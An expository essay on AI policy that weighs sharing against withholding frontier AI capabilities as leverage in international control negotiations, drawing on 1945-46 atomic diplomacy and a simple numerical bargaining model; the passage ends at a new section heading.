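# Whether to share or withhold frontier AI capabilities in international control negotiations

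## The choice between offering a technology and holding it back

A state or company that is ahead in a dangerous technology may want others to accept limits on it, and access to the technology is one of the main things it can bargain with. It can promise access to those who accept the limits. It can also refuse access, perhaps to stay ahead or in the hope that others will then accept the limits. The United States tried pressure and then an offer with the atomic bomb in 1945 and 1946, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now ask whether either approach could work with the most capable AI systems.

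The side that is ahead is the *leader* and the side that is behind is the *follower*. The leader's *lead* is the time the follower would need to match what the leader can do now. *Withholding* means denying someone the technology or its inputs, for whatever reason.

President Donald Trump does not want the United States to share its technological lead with China, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, but in September 2026 the two governments agreed to keep talking about the most advanced AI systems and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi Jinping did not settle their dispute over AI chips and export controls when they met again on 19 November.

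Writers turn to 1945 because influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving up its monopoly. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, treat this as rare, and the nearest parallel they suggest is the effort to put aviation under international control. They also warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome, so they put less weight on the failure of the talks than on how the people involved formed their beliefs and plans. That seems the right way to use the episode.

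Both sharing and withholding have serious advocates. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a set of case studies of security agreements, found that such agreements often gave members clear benefits for joining or staying. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, add that sharing could calm a race by making it less harmful to lose. On the other side, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) interviewed officials, companies and analysts about American AI exports and described a camp that fears exporting chips and models would bring more competitors to the front of the field, each leaving everyone less room for careful testing. The disagreement is partly about which states would receive the technology. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) presents shared AI resources mainly as an incentive for states that are not at the forefront, but a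 close rival may want much more than those states do.

### What there is to offer or deny

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and what the term covers changes quickly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) remarked that the frontier models of a year earlier were already outdated and widely available. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) gives a narrower definition that covers only highly capable models whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety.

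A trained AI model consists of a large set of numbers, the *model weights*. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the computers to run them can use the model without the developer, so a leader that hands over weights cannot take them back. The leader can instead keep the weights and let others use the model over the internet, through the developer's servers. This is *revocable access*, because the developer can monitor how people use the model and cut them off.

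Model weights are easy to copy, but making them takes a great deal of hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises this point against the claim that AI is mere intangible software, noting that development requires hugely expensive equipment and energy. The main physical input is advanced chips, the specialised processors on which developers train and run models. Chips cannot be copied like files, and few countries take part in making the best ones, so governments that want to deny AI to a rival have tended to start with chips. Ho and colleagues (2023) give the example of American, Japanese and Dutch controls that stop sales to China of certain AI chips and of the machines for making chips.

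Offers also differ in how much they change the balance of power between the parties. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on what the US government might give other states, distinguishes *benefit-sharing*, which passes on gains from AI without much altering relative power, from *power-sharing*, which alters it by giving the other side capabilities or decision rights. The essay acknowledges that the line is blurry. Money is the standard example of a benefit, but a large enough sum, given irrevocably, may amount to a transfer of power. The distinction still matters because a state that the leader asks to give up its own advanced AI programme may not settle for benefits alone.

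In the cases that concern us, the leader wants *international control* in return. This means binding limits on a technology that states agree between them, with some means of checking and enforcing those limits. The phrase comes from the atomic debates of the 1940s. International control limits the leader too, unlike an export ban, which the leader imposes on others and under which it can continue as before. *Verification* is how each side checks that the other is keeping the agreement.

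### A bargain over water

Two farmers draw on the same underground reservoir. One has a deep well and owns a drill. Her neighbour has a shallow well that is running dry, and he is saving up for a deep one. If both pump from deep wells without limit, salt water will get into the reservoir and ruin both farms. She would like an agreement that caps her own pumping and keeps him from drilling.

Suppose a farmer wants her neighbor to sign an agreement. She can offer to pipe him some of her water if he signs, which is an *inducement*, something of value promised in return for a concession. If she already sells him water, she can threaten to close the pipe unless he signs. Whether the water serves as an inducement or a threat depends on what he had before. Similarly, a state that has never had access to frontier AI will probably see an offer of access as a reward, while one whose firms have come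 to rely on it may see the same terms as pressure.

Each farmer's *outside option* is what that farmer can expect if they reach no agreement. He would get by for three years and then drill, while she would have the only deep well for those three years and then see the reservoir fail. Suppose he would accept as little as ten cubic metres of water a day rather than wait, and she would give up as much as fifteen to avoid a second deep well. Any amount between ten and fifteen leaves both better off than no deal, and these amounts make up the *bargaining range*.

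The range of possible deals changes with each side's outside option. If a cheap contractor arrives and the neighbour can drill next spring, he may want seventeen cubic metres, and then no deal is possible, even though both farmers are as reasonable as before. If she persuades the contractor to turn him away, he may settle for six. The main way withholding can help a leader bargain is by making the follower's outside option worse. But withholding that works very well can also remove the leader's own reason to negotiate. If her refusals keep him from drilling for twenty years, the second well no longer worries her much, and she may stop wanting an agreement.

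In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon gave the bargaining range the form that most later writers use. In his account the outside option is fighting, and the range contains the settlements that both states prefer to the gamble of war. In most discussions of AI the outside option is a continued race, though war is still a possibility. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have gone to war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. It argues that they are unlikely to do so over AI, partly because policymakers may dismiss the danger as science fiction and partly because the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, but it does not rule it out.

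It is hard to say in advance how much room these outside options leave for a deal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that a state's incentive to sign may depend sensitively on the gap between the leader and the next closest state. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. If he is right, Beijing sees its outside option as fairly good and will want a lot in return for restraint. The room for a deal also depends heavily on how bad each side expects an unlimited race to be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a formal model to show that a halt on both sides can be consistent with each state's self-interest. In the farmers' terms, a neighbour who is sufficiently afraid of salt water might agree not to drill in exchange for very little piped water, or none.

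A deal inside the range can still fail. Suppose the farmers settle on twelve cubic metres a day, and the neighbour fills in the shaft he has begun and spends his savings on seed. She can then close the pipe, and he can't make her reopen it. Because he foresees this, he refuses an offer he would accept if he could rely on it. This is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and a reason to break it. If she paid him with the drill itself, she would instead have to rely on his promise.

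The problem is worst for states when power shifts quickly. Powell (2006) argued that large, rapid shifts in the distribution of power can break down bargaining and lead to war even when there are terms both sides would prefer to war. *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes how China could face the same problem if it stopped its most advanced work in return for promised benefits, and the United States then broke its promise and kept complete control of the technology.

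The farmers might get around this by moving in small steps. He stops digging but leaves the shaft open, and she pipes water for a month. He then sells some of his equipment, and she signs a one-year contract. Each reads the other's meter to verify compliance. This is a *staged exchange*, an agreement carried out in steps, in which each side's next concession depends on the other's last one.

### Three reasons for holding back

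A leader may withhold a technology because it is dangerous in anyone's hands, or because the leader wants to stay ahead or get something in exchange. These motives can look identical from outside, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what would end the denial.

In the spring of 2026 the American developer Anthropic kept its model Mythos from public release so that hackers could not exploit it, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports. This is withholding for safety, and it would end if the danger fell, through changes such as better safeguards or better defences among the likely victims. No foreign government could obtain the model by conceding something on another matter, and if one could, the safety argument would look rather weak. A government that calls a system too dangerous for anyone but keeps using it against its rivals is at least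 partly protecting an advantage.

In November 2026, Trump gave an unusually clear example of withholding a technology to keep an advantage. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports a television interview in which he suggested that China might be allowed to buy the chipmaker Nvidia's Blackwell processors after two or three years, when newer designs have overtaken them. The timing would depend on American progress, and nothing China did would bring the date forward. There is a respectable case for such a policy. The Carnegie Endowment found that its supporters often expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years, in which case even a brief delay for a rival may justify the policy's drawbacks. But the policy is not bargaining, because the United States is asking China for nothing in return.

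A country that withholds a technology to extract a concession has to state what the follower must do to end the denial, and the follower has to expect access once it has done it. Followers can use the method too. When Washington tightened its chip rules in November 2026, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States pressed ahead. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* notes that China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and that the suspension was about to expire. Washington could therefore see what Beijing might withhold and what would prevent it from doing so.

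A condition does little good if meeting it brings no prompt result. The Carnegie Endowment describes a deal between Microsoft and G42, the leading technology company of the United Arab Emirates. G42 had reportedly met at least some of the conditions by selling its stakes in Chinese firms and removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, but Microsoft was still waiting for export licences while the US and Emirati governments negotiated. Emirati sources said that China, a rival supplier, pointed to the delay as proof that the United States was an unreliable partner.

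Most real policies mix the three motives, sometimes harmlessly. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI have proposed that Washington grant access to American chips to countries that adopt safety and security rules, which might require them to report AI incidents and guard model weights against theft. These concessions make the chips safer to share, so the leader can bargain over access without abandoning its reason for restricting it. A government's position is much weaker when it defends a chip ban on safety grounds and then offers to lift it for better terms of trade, because either it overstated the danger or it is giving up safety for commercial gain.

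A follower that cannot tell the motives apart may assume the least friendly one. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that if the United States treats frontier AI only as an asset to deny to China, Beijing will see every safety standard as a possible way to exclude it. Something like this had already happened at talks in Switzerland in 2024, which the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reconstructs from attendees' accounts. The American delegation came to discuss the danger of runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation dismissed that as academic and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability.

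## Pressure and then an offer: the atomic bomb in the diplomacy of 1945

By the time Japan surrendered in August 1945, American and British insiders had been arguing for over a year over what to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb. The United States was ahead of the Soviets, its wartime ally, but nobody in Washington knew how long the lead would last. In September the Secretary of State went to a peace conference hoping that the American monopoly would make Moscow easier to deal with. In December he went to Moscow and proposed talks on international control.

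### The advice to tell Moscow early

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt in August, and asked both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating over its control. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's summary of the memorandum he prepared for Roosevelt that July, Bohr expected an arms race after the war and thought that only international control could prevent it. He wanted a complete exchange of information, some guarantee of common security, and cooperation between scientists across borders. He did not explain how this would work, including who would inspect whom or what would become of the weapons and the plants.

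Roosevelt and Churchill both turned Bohr down. In *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), the note of their talk at Hyde Park that September, they rejected informing the world with a view to an agreement on control, and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. ("Tube alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project.) Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, later had to ask the British for a copy of the note, and Churchill enclosed a photograph of it with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

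Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, was appalled when he found out how much Roosevelt had settled with Churchill. He complained to his colleague James Conant, in the Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), that the president had negotiated over post-war atomic relations without his own experts' advice and had only partly thought the matter through. Five days later the two men wrote to Stimson. They thought other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials, and they warned that too much secrecy might start a race with the Soviet Union. They proposed sharing the science with every country, keeping the manufacturing and military details secret, and giving an international organisation the right to inspect. Later American offers mostly kept this distinction, with the government ready to share science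 but not know-how.

In 1945 the Interim Committee, which Stimson had convened to consider what the bomb meant for the war and the peace, came to share part of Bohr's view. Its members agreed unanimously that the president would do well to tell the Russians about the weapon if a suitable occasion arose. According to a book extract from Macmillan, Truman and Churchill both disliked the idea until news came of the first successful test in July. At the Potsdam conference, Truman then told Stalin only that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive power, and did not raise international control. Three Soviet officials at Potsdam remembered Stalin concluding that he must speed up his own project, or the Americans would use theirs to shape the post-war settlement, as the historian David Holloway recounts in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*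 (2018).

### Byrnes in London

James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had been one of the Interim Committee members who at first opposed telling Stalin anything. In September he left for London, where the foreign ministers of the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, France and China were to begin work on the peace treaties. TIME's *The Secret* reports that just before leaving he attacked loose talk about giving the secret away. Stimson wrote in his diary that Byrnes meant to have "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket during the conference", according to the US Energy Department's online history of these months (OSTI).

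Byrnes seems to have expected the bomb to make the Soviet side more amenable in general. Washington and London refused to discuss treaties with Romania and Bulgaria until those countries had broader governments, while Moscow wanted a trusteeship over part of Libya and a share in running occupied Japan. Byrnes was withholding the technology in the hope of concessions, but nobody told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that conceding any of these points would bring him information about atomic energy or a limit on American bombs. Holloway found no substantive discussion of the bomb between the two governments from Hiroshima until June 1946, only talks about the arrangements for a United Nations commission.

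Stalin had prepared for such pressure. Pechatnov (1999), in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*, published the cables that Stalin sent to Molotov while on holiday on the Black Sea, and concludes from them that Stalin thought extra toughness was the best way to devalue the American weapon. Two days into the conference, Stalin told Molotov not to fear a session that ended without decisions on the major issues. On 27 September he told him to be completely adamant even if the Americans made concessions, and added that if the conference failed, the failure would be Byrnes's. Molotov (1945), in *Telegram from Foreign Affairs of the USSR, V.M. Molotov*, agreed the next day that it was better to let the meeting fail than to make significant concessions. At one tense moment, Molotov asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. The conference broke up in early October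 without even a final communiqué.

The same cables make it hard to blame the collapse on the bomb alone. The formal deadlock was over procedure. Stalin was furious that Molotov had let France and China into discussions of the Balkan treaties, and on 22 September Molotov demanded that the ministers reverse the arrangement. Molotov was also willing to settle if the Americans gave way on either the Balkans or Japan, but they would not. The conference would quite possibly have collapsed over these quarrels even if the atomic bomb had not existed.

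Byrnes brought an inducement to London as well as a threat. He proposed a treaty to keep Germany disarmed for twenty to twenty-five years, which he thought would meet Soviet fears of another German attack. Molotov was interested, but Stalin saw the proposal as a manoeuvre to give the United States an equal role in Europe and make the Soviet Union's own alliances worthless. He told Molotov to insist on a pact against Japan first. Although the treaty did not concern atomic energy, Stalin's response bears on what an atomic offer could have achieved, because he treated a conciliatory proposal with much the same suspicion as a threat.

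Byrnes later defended his stand in his memoirs, describing the London conference as a test of strength from which the Soviet leaders learned that they could not force the Americans to accept Soviet terms. He may be partly right, but he credits American willingness to let a conference fail, which he could have shown without a bomb.

### Stimson's alternative

On 11 September, the day the London conference opened, Stimson gave Truman a proposal for the opposite approach. He had only recently given up on leverage himself. In a paper he gave Truman in July, he had doubted that the United States could safely share the discovery with Russia under any system of control until Russia put its own proposed constitution into effect, and he had wanted to explore how the American head start might help bring this about. In the September proposal, *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President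 Truman*, Stimson (1945) told the president that if the United States made internal reform a condition of sharing, Russians would resent the demand so much that reform would become less likely. He still wanted the reform, but he expected it to come slowly and did not think the United States could safely wait for it.

He proposed that the United States approach Moscow directly after discussing the matter with the British. The United States would stop improving and manufacturing the bomb as a military weapon if the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to do the same. It would impound the bombs it already had if all three promised never to use one in war unless all three consented. The three countries might also exchange the benefits of future work on atomic energy for commercial or humanitarian purposes. France and China could join afterwards, and the agreement would eventually become part of the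 United Nations system.

In *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy and successor, supported the plan on the understanding that it did not include revealing how to make the weapon. The commercial exchange was benefit-sharing. The rule on use went much further and amounted to power-sharing, because it would have given Stalin a veto over American use of the only atomic weapons in existence. In return, the Soviet Union would have given up a bomb it did not yet have. Stimson did not say how anyone would check that it had done so, which was a large gap in a plan to stop a closed society from building a bomb in secret.

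Stimson argued against an implied threat. People in many countries already saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet power in Europe, he reasoned, and the Soviet government must have noticed. Britain was in effect a partner in the project, so if Washington did not invite Moscow in, it would be maintaining an Anglo-American bloc against its ally, and Moscow would respond with a secret and rather desperate arms race. Negotiating on other matters with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would make the Soviets more suspicious and push their scientists to work harder. A Soviet Union that got the bomb in that spirit would be much less likely to accept control of it later. Stimson admitted that an early approach was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might bring a Soviet bomb a little sooner. He thought the risk of not making one was greater, because he cared less about whether Russia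 needed four years or twenty to build a bomb than about whether it was a willing partner when it succeeded.

The memorandum's best-known sentence is that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". This is weak as a rule for dealing with Stalin, and the fate of the German treaty is evidence against it. But the argument does not depend on it, because if the monopoly was going to end anyway, a leader would do well to settle terms while it still had something the follower wanted, whatever the follower's character.

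Stimson cared most that the offer be an American proposal, backed by Britain and made directly to the Russians. He expected a conference of many nations to produce loose debate that Moscow would not take seriously, and he thought an approach that followed a series of express or implied threats would also fare badly. Byrnes was then in London with the bomb as an implied threat, and two months later the government chose a conference of many nations.

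### The cabinet of 21 September

Stimson presented his plan to the cabinet on his last day in office. OSTI describes the cabinet as unenthusiastic, but the notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945) suggest more support. Six of those present agreed with him outright, among them Patterson and Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, who said there was no alternative. Several others leaned toward his view, and three opposed him. Three more wanted further study or a delay of six months, though one, Julius Krug, agreed with Stimson on the substance.

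Stimson mainly argued that there was no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, said that nobody could restrain science. Abe Fortas of the Interior Department argued that secrecy would hold back industrial uses of atomic energy, and that once industry used it, the bomb would not stay secret for long.

Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson led the other side. He said that if the United States gave away this information, it would have to do the same for every other weapon to be consistent, and might receive nothing in return. He recalled that the country had scrapped much of its navy after an earlier war and then ignored the danger until the Japanese attacked. If it gave away the bomb, he said, it might as well give up on having an adequate army, navy and air force. Attorney General Tom Clark wanted the country to maintain its military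 strength, and Agriculture Secretary Clinton Anderson thought it should keep the secret.

Vinson was answering a proposal that Stimson had not made. Stimson's memorandum was about a mutual halt, and Truman told the meeting that they were considering exchanging only scientific knowledge, not industrial know-how. But the argument had become one about giving away the secret, and Stimson had little chance of winning that argument in public. OSTI reports that in polls that month about 70 per cent of the public, and more than 90 per cent of the congressmen questioned, objected to sharing atomic secrets with other nations. A newspaper report of the time, *Atomic Bomb Secret* in Papers Past, said Truman believed he could rightly keep his greatest secret from Stalin because Stalin had kept his rocket guns and tanks secret during the war.

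The armed services made a more careful case for holding back. According to an archive's summary, *Pages 69-71 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman* (2023), the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the existing secrets for now. They reasoned that other countries would probably need several years to catch up, that no system of control yet existed, and that American cities were vulnerable to atomic attack. They also thought that a one-sided disclosure would do little to reduce distrust and that Moscow might take it as weakness. Yet they urged the president to pursue political controls promptly, because the monopoly would not last. Their position, that negotiation should come before disclosure, is coherent and closer to Stimson's than Vinson's was. James Forrestal, the Navy Secretary, was less interested in negotiating. *Pages 67-68 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman* (2023) records his advice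 to bide one's time and, failing that, to take the matter to the UN Security Council.

Acheson tried to address the worry about giving everything and getting nothing. His memorandum, as summarized in *Pages 15-18 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman* (2023), recommended approaching the Soviet Union soon and exchanging scientific information gradually, with both sides renouncing further weapons work under adequate inspection. The first approach would disclose nothing substantial beyond what the government had already made public. He also warned that Moscow might see joint development with Britain and Canada as a hostile act.

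Truman did not choose between sharing atomic information with the Soviet Union and withholding it. He had told Stimson he agreed that the United States should take Russia into its confidence. On 3 October he asked Congress to support international arrangements for renouncing the bomb, but he named Britain and Canada as the first partners for discussion and left out the Soviet Union. Five days later he told reporters that the United States would not share the engineering details with anyone.

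### From delay to an offer

Byrnes returned from London with no faith in the bomb as a diplomatic weapon, but he did not turn to negotiation immediately. On 10 October he told his colleagues that the United States must first see whether it could work out "a decent peace", and that he would plead with Truman not to press for international consultation. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) for that day also record Forrestal asking whether they were going to turn the bomb over to "a piece of paper".

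Byrnes was resentful, but he also had a serious reason for doubt. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the bomb, told him that the government should have approached Stalin a month earlier. In the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945) for 23 October, Byrnes recounts replying that cooperation depended on free inspection at all times. He told Oppenheimer that American representatives could hardly move around Romania or Bulgaria, and that things were surely worse in Russia itself. Oppenheimer, he said, finally conceded that the situation was pretty bad. Patterson told the same meeting that Stimson's plan relied on a right of visitation, although Stimson had written nothing of the kind.

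The United States needed a policy on the bomb by mid-November, when the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, were due in Washington to discuss it. A week before they arrived, it still had none. On 3 November Byrnes asked Bush for one. Bush proposed to move in stages from open laboratories to a ban on weapons, with negotiations at the United Nations. Byrnes liked the proposal, and OSTI suggests this was because handing the subject to the United Nations spared him from dealing directly with the Soviets on anything of substance.

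He asked what the United States would do with its bombs in the meantime. In *Memorandum by the Director of the Office of Scientific Research and Development*, Bush and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project (the American bomb programme), answered tentatively that it would go on producing the explosive material. Once talks had gone far enough, it could announce that it would store the material as bars instead of assembling bombs, and later invite inspectors to verify this. The only drawback, they wrote, was that the material would be unavailable for bombs without a period of preparation. The United States could therefore signal good will while giving up little, and could reverse the step if it chose.

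In their declaration of 15 November, Truman, Attlee and King offered to exchange basic scientific information at once with any nation that would do the same. They would withhold detailed information about the practical uses of atomic energy until there were effective and enforceable safeguards against its use for destruction, because building a bomb requires much of the same knowledge as running a power plant. They asked the United Nations to set up a commission to propose how to share information, establish safeguards and eliminate atomic weapons, in separate stages.

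Bush had wanted the Soviet Union to join in making the proposal. The three leaders went ahead without it, so Moscow learned of the offer only after it had been completed by the bloc that Stimson and Acheson had warned about. Documents on Irish Foreign Policy contains a diplomat's second-hand account from around this time that the Russians regarded the three countries' atomic policy as a not very intelligent attempt at power politics. The account is weak evidence, because the informant also mistakenly believed that Soviet scientists were a few months from completing a bomb.

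Byrnes seems to have taken the proposal to Moscow because failure in London had removed his reason to resist, and Attlee's visit and Bush's plan then gave him something he could support at little risk. Washington also wanted to get the foreign ministers talking again. TIME's *Mission to Moscow* reports that the United States initiated the December meeting and that American officials were wary of predicting success. Zaidi and Dafoe, following the historian Gregg Herken, say that Byrnes accepted the cooperative approach once he realised that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations. That fits what happened in London, but it does not explain why he still wanted delay in October, when he had already lost faith in the bomb.

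Byrnes presented a State Department version of Bush's plan, and Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission that would study the control of atomic energy. The General Assembly authorised the commission in January 1946. In *The Race to Nonproliferation*, Summerscales (2026) correctly counts this as a three-way agreement between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, but the parties had agreed only on where to negotiate. Holloway calls it a kind of scheduling discussion. Stalin gave up nothing by accepting, and his bomb project continued as before.

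### How long the monopoly would last

Every position in these arguments depended on a guess about how long the American lead would last. Bush and Conant had said four years. Stimson's range of four to twenty years was for Russia working without American help, and Patterson told Truman that it came from the scientists, industrialists and army officers who had worked most closely on the bomb. By late October Patterson was reporting that all the scientists put it at five to fifteen. Groves's estimate was at the high end, around twenty years. In April, his *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) had also argued that a continued American lead would greatly improve the chances of world peace, which gave a reason for staying ahead even if the United States got nothing in exchange.

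The Soviet Union surprised most American planners by testing a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The test was behind the Soviet project's own schedule, since Igor Kurchatov, its scientific head, had first promised a bomb for 1947.

Groves's main mistake was about uranium. He believed it was scarce and worked hard to keep it in Western hands, and in December 1945 he claimed that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium. The shortage was real for a while. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that in August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where its uranium would come from. In 1946 its prospectors found very large deposits in the part of Germany it occupied. By 1951 the Soviet project employed over 600,000 people, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe. Bush and Conant had correctly told Stimson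 in 1944 that nobody could monopolise the raw materials.

Patterson's experts should not get too much credit for the date, though, because they were estimating an unaided Soviet programme, and the real one had a great deal of help. Some of it came from the American government, which released an official history of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth on 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima. The Smyth Report explained the general physics and described the methods that had worked for separating uranium and producing plutonium. It left out the design of the bomb, but a rival could learn from it which routes were worth pursuing.

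Spies supplied much of the rest. A British report showing that a bomb was feasible had reached Moscow by October 1941, before the Manhattan Project was properly under way. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later passed on key facts about plutonium and a detailed description of the bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. The first Soviet bomb used that design because its makers were under pressure to build one quickly. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, but more slowly. No one knows how much more slowly, so an unaided Soviet bomb might have arrived well inside the experts' range instead of at its early end.

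The declaration of November offered basic science, which Soviet physicists already had, and the design that Vinson wanted to protect was already in Moscow too. In the autumn of 1945 the Soviet Union still lacked uranium, working plants and the industrial experience to run them, and the United States intended to withhold the industrial know-how until safeguards existed. The information Washington could most easily share was therefore of little use to Stalin. The Americans could not have known this for certain, though some suspected it. A digest from the Soviet news agency TASS reported that a witness named Shapley had told members of Congress that the Soviet Union already knew the bomb's technical and theoretical secrets.

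### What historians dispute

Historians have long disagreed about how far American leaders meant the bomb as a weapon against Moscow. The National Security Archive lists as one of its main questions whether Truman authorised the bombing of Japan to intimidate the Soviets or chiefly to end the war. Gar Alperovitz's *Atomic Diplomacy* (1965) gave the Soviet motive a central place. Barton Bernstein's *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb* (1975) traces the diplomatic purpose back to Roosevelt, who kept the project secret from Russia as well as from Germany, but treats the pressure on Moscow as a bonus rather than the reason for the bombing. Herken's *The Winning Weapon* (1980) follows the same hopes into peacetime and finds that the monopoly delivered very little. The diplomacy of September 1945 matters more than Hiroshima to the question of withholding, and is better documented. Byrnes hoped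 for leverage, by Stimson's account, and Stalin assumed the Americans would seek it.

It is harder to say whether any offer could have moved Stalin. He made the bomb the highest priority of the Soviet state on 20 August 1945, three weeks before Stimson wrote his memorandum and before Byrnes reached London. Neither an American threat in September nor the lack of an American offer can therefore have started the programme. At most they affected how hard Stalin pushed it and what he would have accepted in return for stopping. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), see Stalin as set on having his own bomb whatever Washington proposed. Holloway shared much of Bohr's outlook when he began his research, but no longer did by the end. He finds it very hard to imagine Stalin treating the bomb as a common danger, and notes that Truman did not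 see it that way either.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure of the 1946 negotiations "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The two governments expected different things, their interests clashed around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. This is in slight tension with their own warning that a single large shock could have changed the outcome. Both claims can be true if the shock had to come before the two governments had settled into their positions, in which case 1945 is the year to examine.

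But the government never made the private offer to Moscow that Stimson recommended. It went straight from an unstated threat to a public proposal from three allies. Oppenheimer later criticised the government for relying on United Nations forums without real diplomatic power instead of dealing directly with the Soviet leaders. Holloway proposes a smaller step than Stimson did. He thinks Truman should have told Stalin at Potsdam that both countries were working on the bomb and would need to discuss how to handle it after the war. Holloway believes Stalin would still have wanted his own bomb and would probably have taken even this as a threat, but that the bomb might have damaged relations somewhat less.

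## When trading technology for restraint leaves both sides better off

Nobody can say what Stalin would have accepted in 1945 to stop his bomb project, or how much Truman would have given. But a small model can show what such a bargain depends on. The model below is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

### A worked example

A leader and a follower race for a prize worth V to the winner. The follower wins with probability p. Each side loses c by racing, and the race adds x to the chance of a disaster in which each side would lose D. The follower can instead agree to stay out of the race in return for a transfer worth S, and the leader then collects the prize.

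A follower that races can expect pV − c − xD, so it accepts any transfer for which

S ≥ pV − c − xD.

The leader can expect (1 − p)V − c − xD from a race and V − S from a deal. It therefore offers any transfer for which

S ≤ V − (1 − p)V + c + xD,

and the right-hand side simplifies to pV + c + xD.

Suppose the prize is worth V = 100 and the follower has a p = 0.3 chance of winning it. If they race, each side spends c = 10 and faces an added x = 0.1 chance of losing D = 100. The follower's chance at the prize is worth 30, but racing would take away 10 in spending and 10 in expected harm, so it accepts any transfer worth at least 10. The leader would give up as much as 50, made up of 30 to be sure of the prize, 10 to avoid spending on the race and 10 to avoid the danger. Any transfer between 10 and 50 therefore suits both. At 30, for example, each side is 20 better off than if they had raced.

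The width of the range of acceptable deals depends entirely on the costs and danger that both sides avoid. A higher chance of winning for the follower raises both limits by the same amount, because the leader gains whatever the follower gives up by staying out. Doubling the prize also raises both limits equally, for the same reason. If neither side believes the danger is real, the range narrows to between 20 and 40.

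Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, used a formal model to show that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Such races should leave more room for a deal, provided both sides recognise the danger.

Now suppose the leader withholds chips and the follower's chance of winning falls to 0.1. The range becomes −10 to 30, as wide as before. In this example, withholding changes who gains from a deal but not whether one is possible. A transfer of 30, which used to split the gains equally, is now the most the leader would give. The negative numbers mean that the follower would rather give something up than race. In practice it could stop racing, and a leader that expected this would see no need to offer anything.

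If the follower responds by building its own chips and its chance recovers to 0.3, the range returns to 10 to 50. The leader has then gained no bargaining advantage, and the follower may have less use for what the leader can offer.

Denial can also work by raising the follower's costs of racing. If the follower's chance of winning stays at 0.3 but its costs rise from 10 to 20, it will accept as little as 0, while the leader will still offer as much as 50. This makes a deal easier to reach, although the leader captures most of the benefit if it bargains hard.

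| Case | Least the follower accepts | Most the leader offers | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Denial cuts the follower's chance to 0.1 | −10 | 30 | 40 |
| The follower's chance recovers to 0.3 | 10 | 50 | 40 |
| Denial doubles the follower's costs instead | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Neither side believes in the danger | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| The prize doubles | 40 | 80 | 40 |

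All of this treats the transfer like cash and assumes that the leader will actually pay it.

### Paying in knowledge

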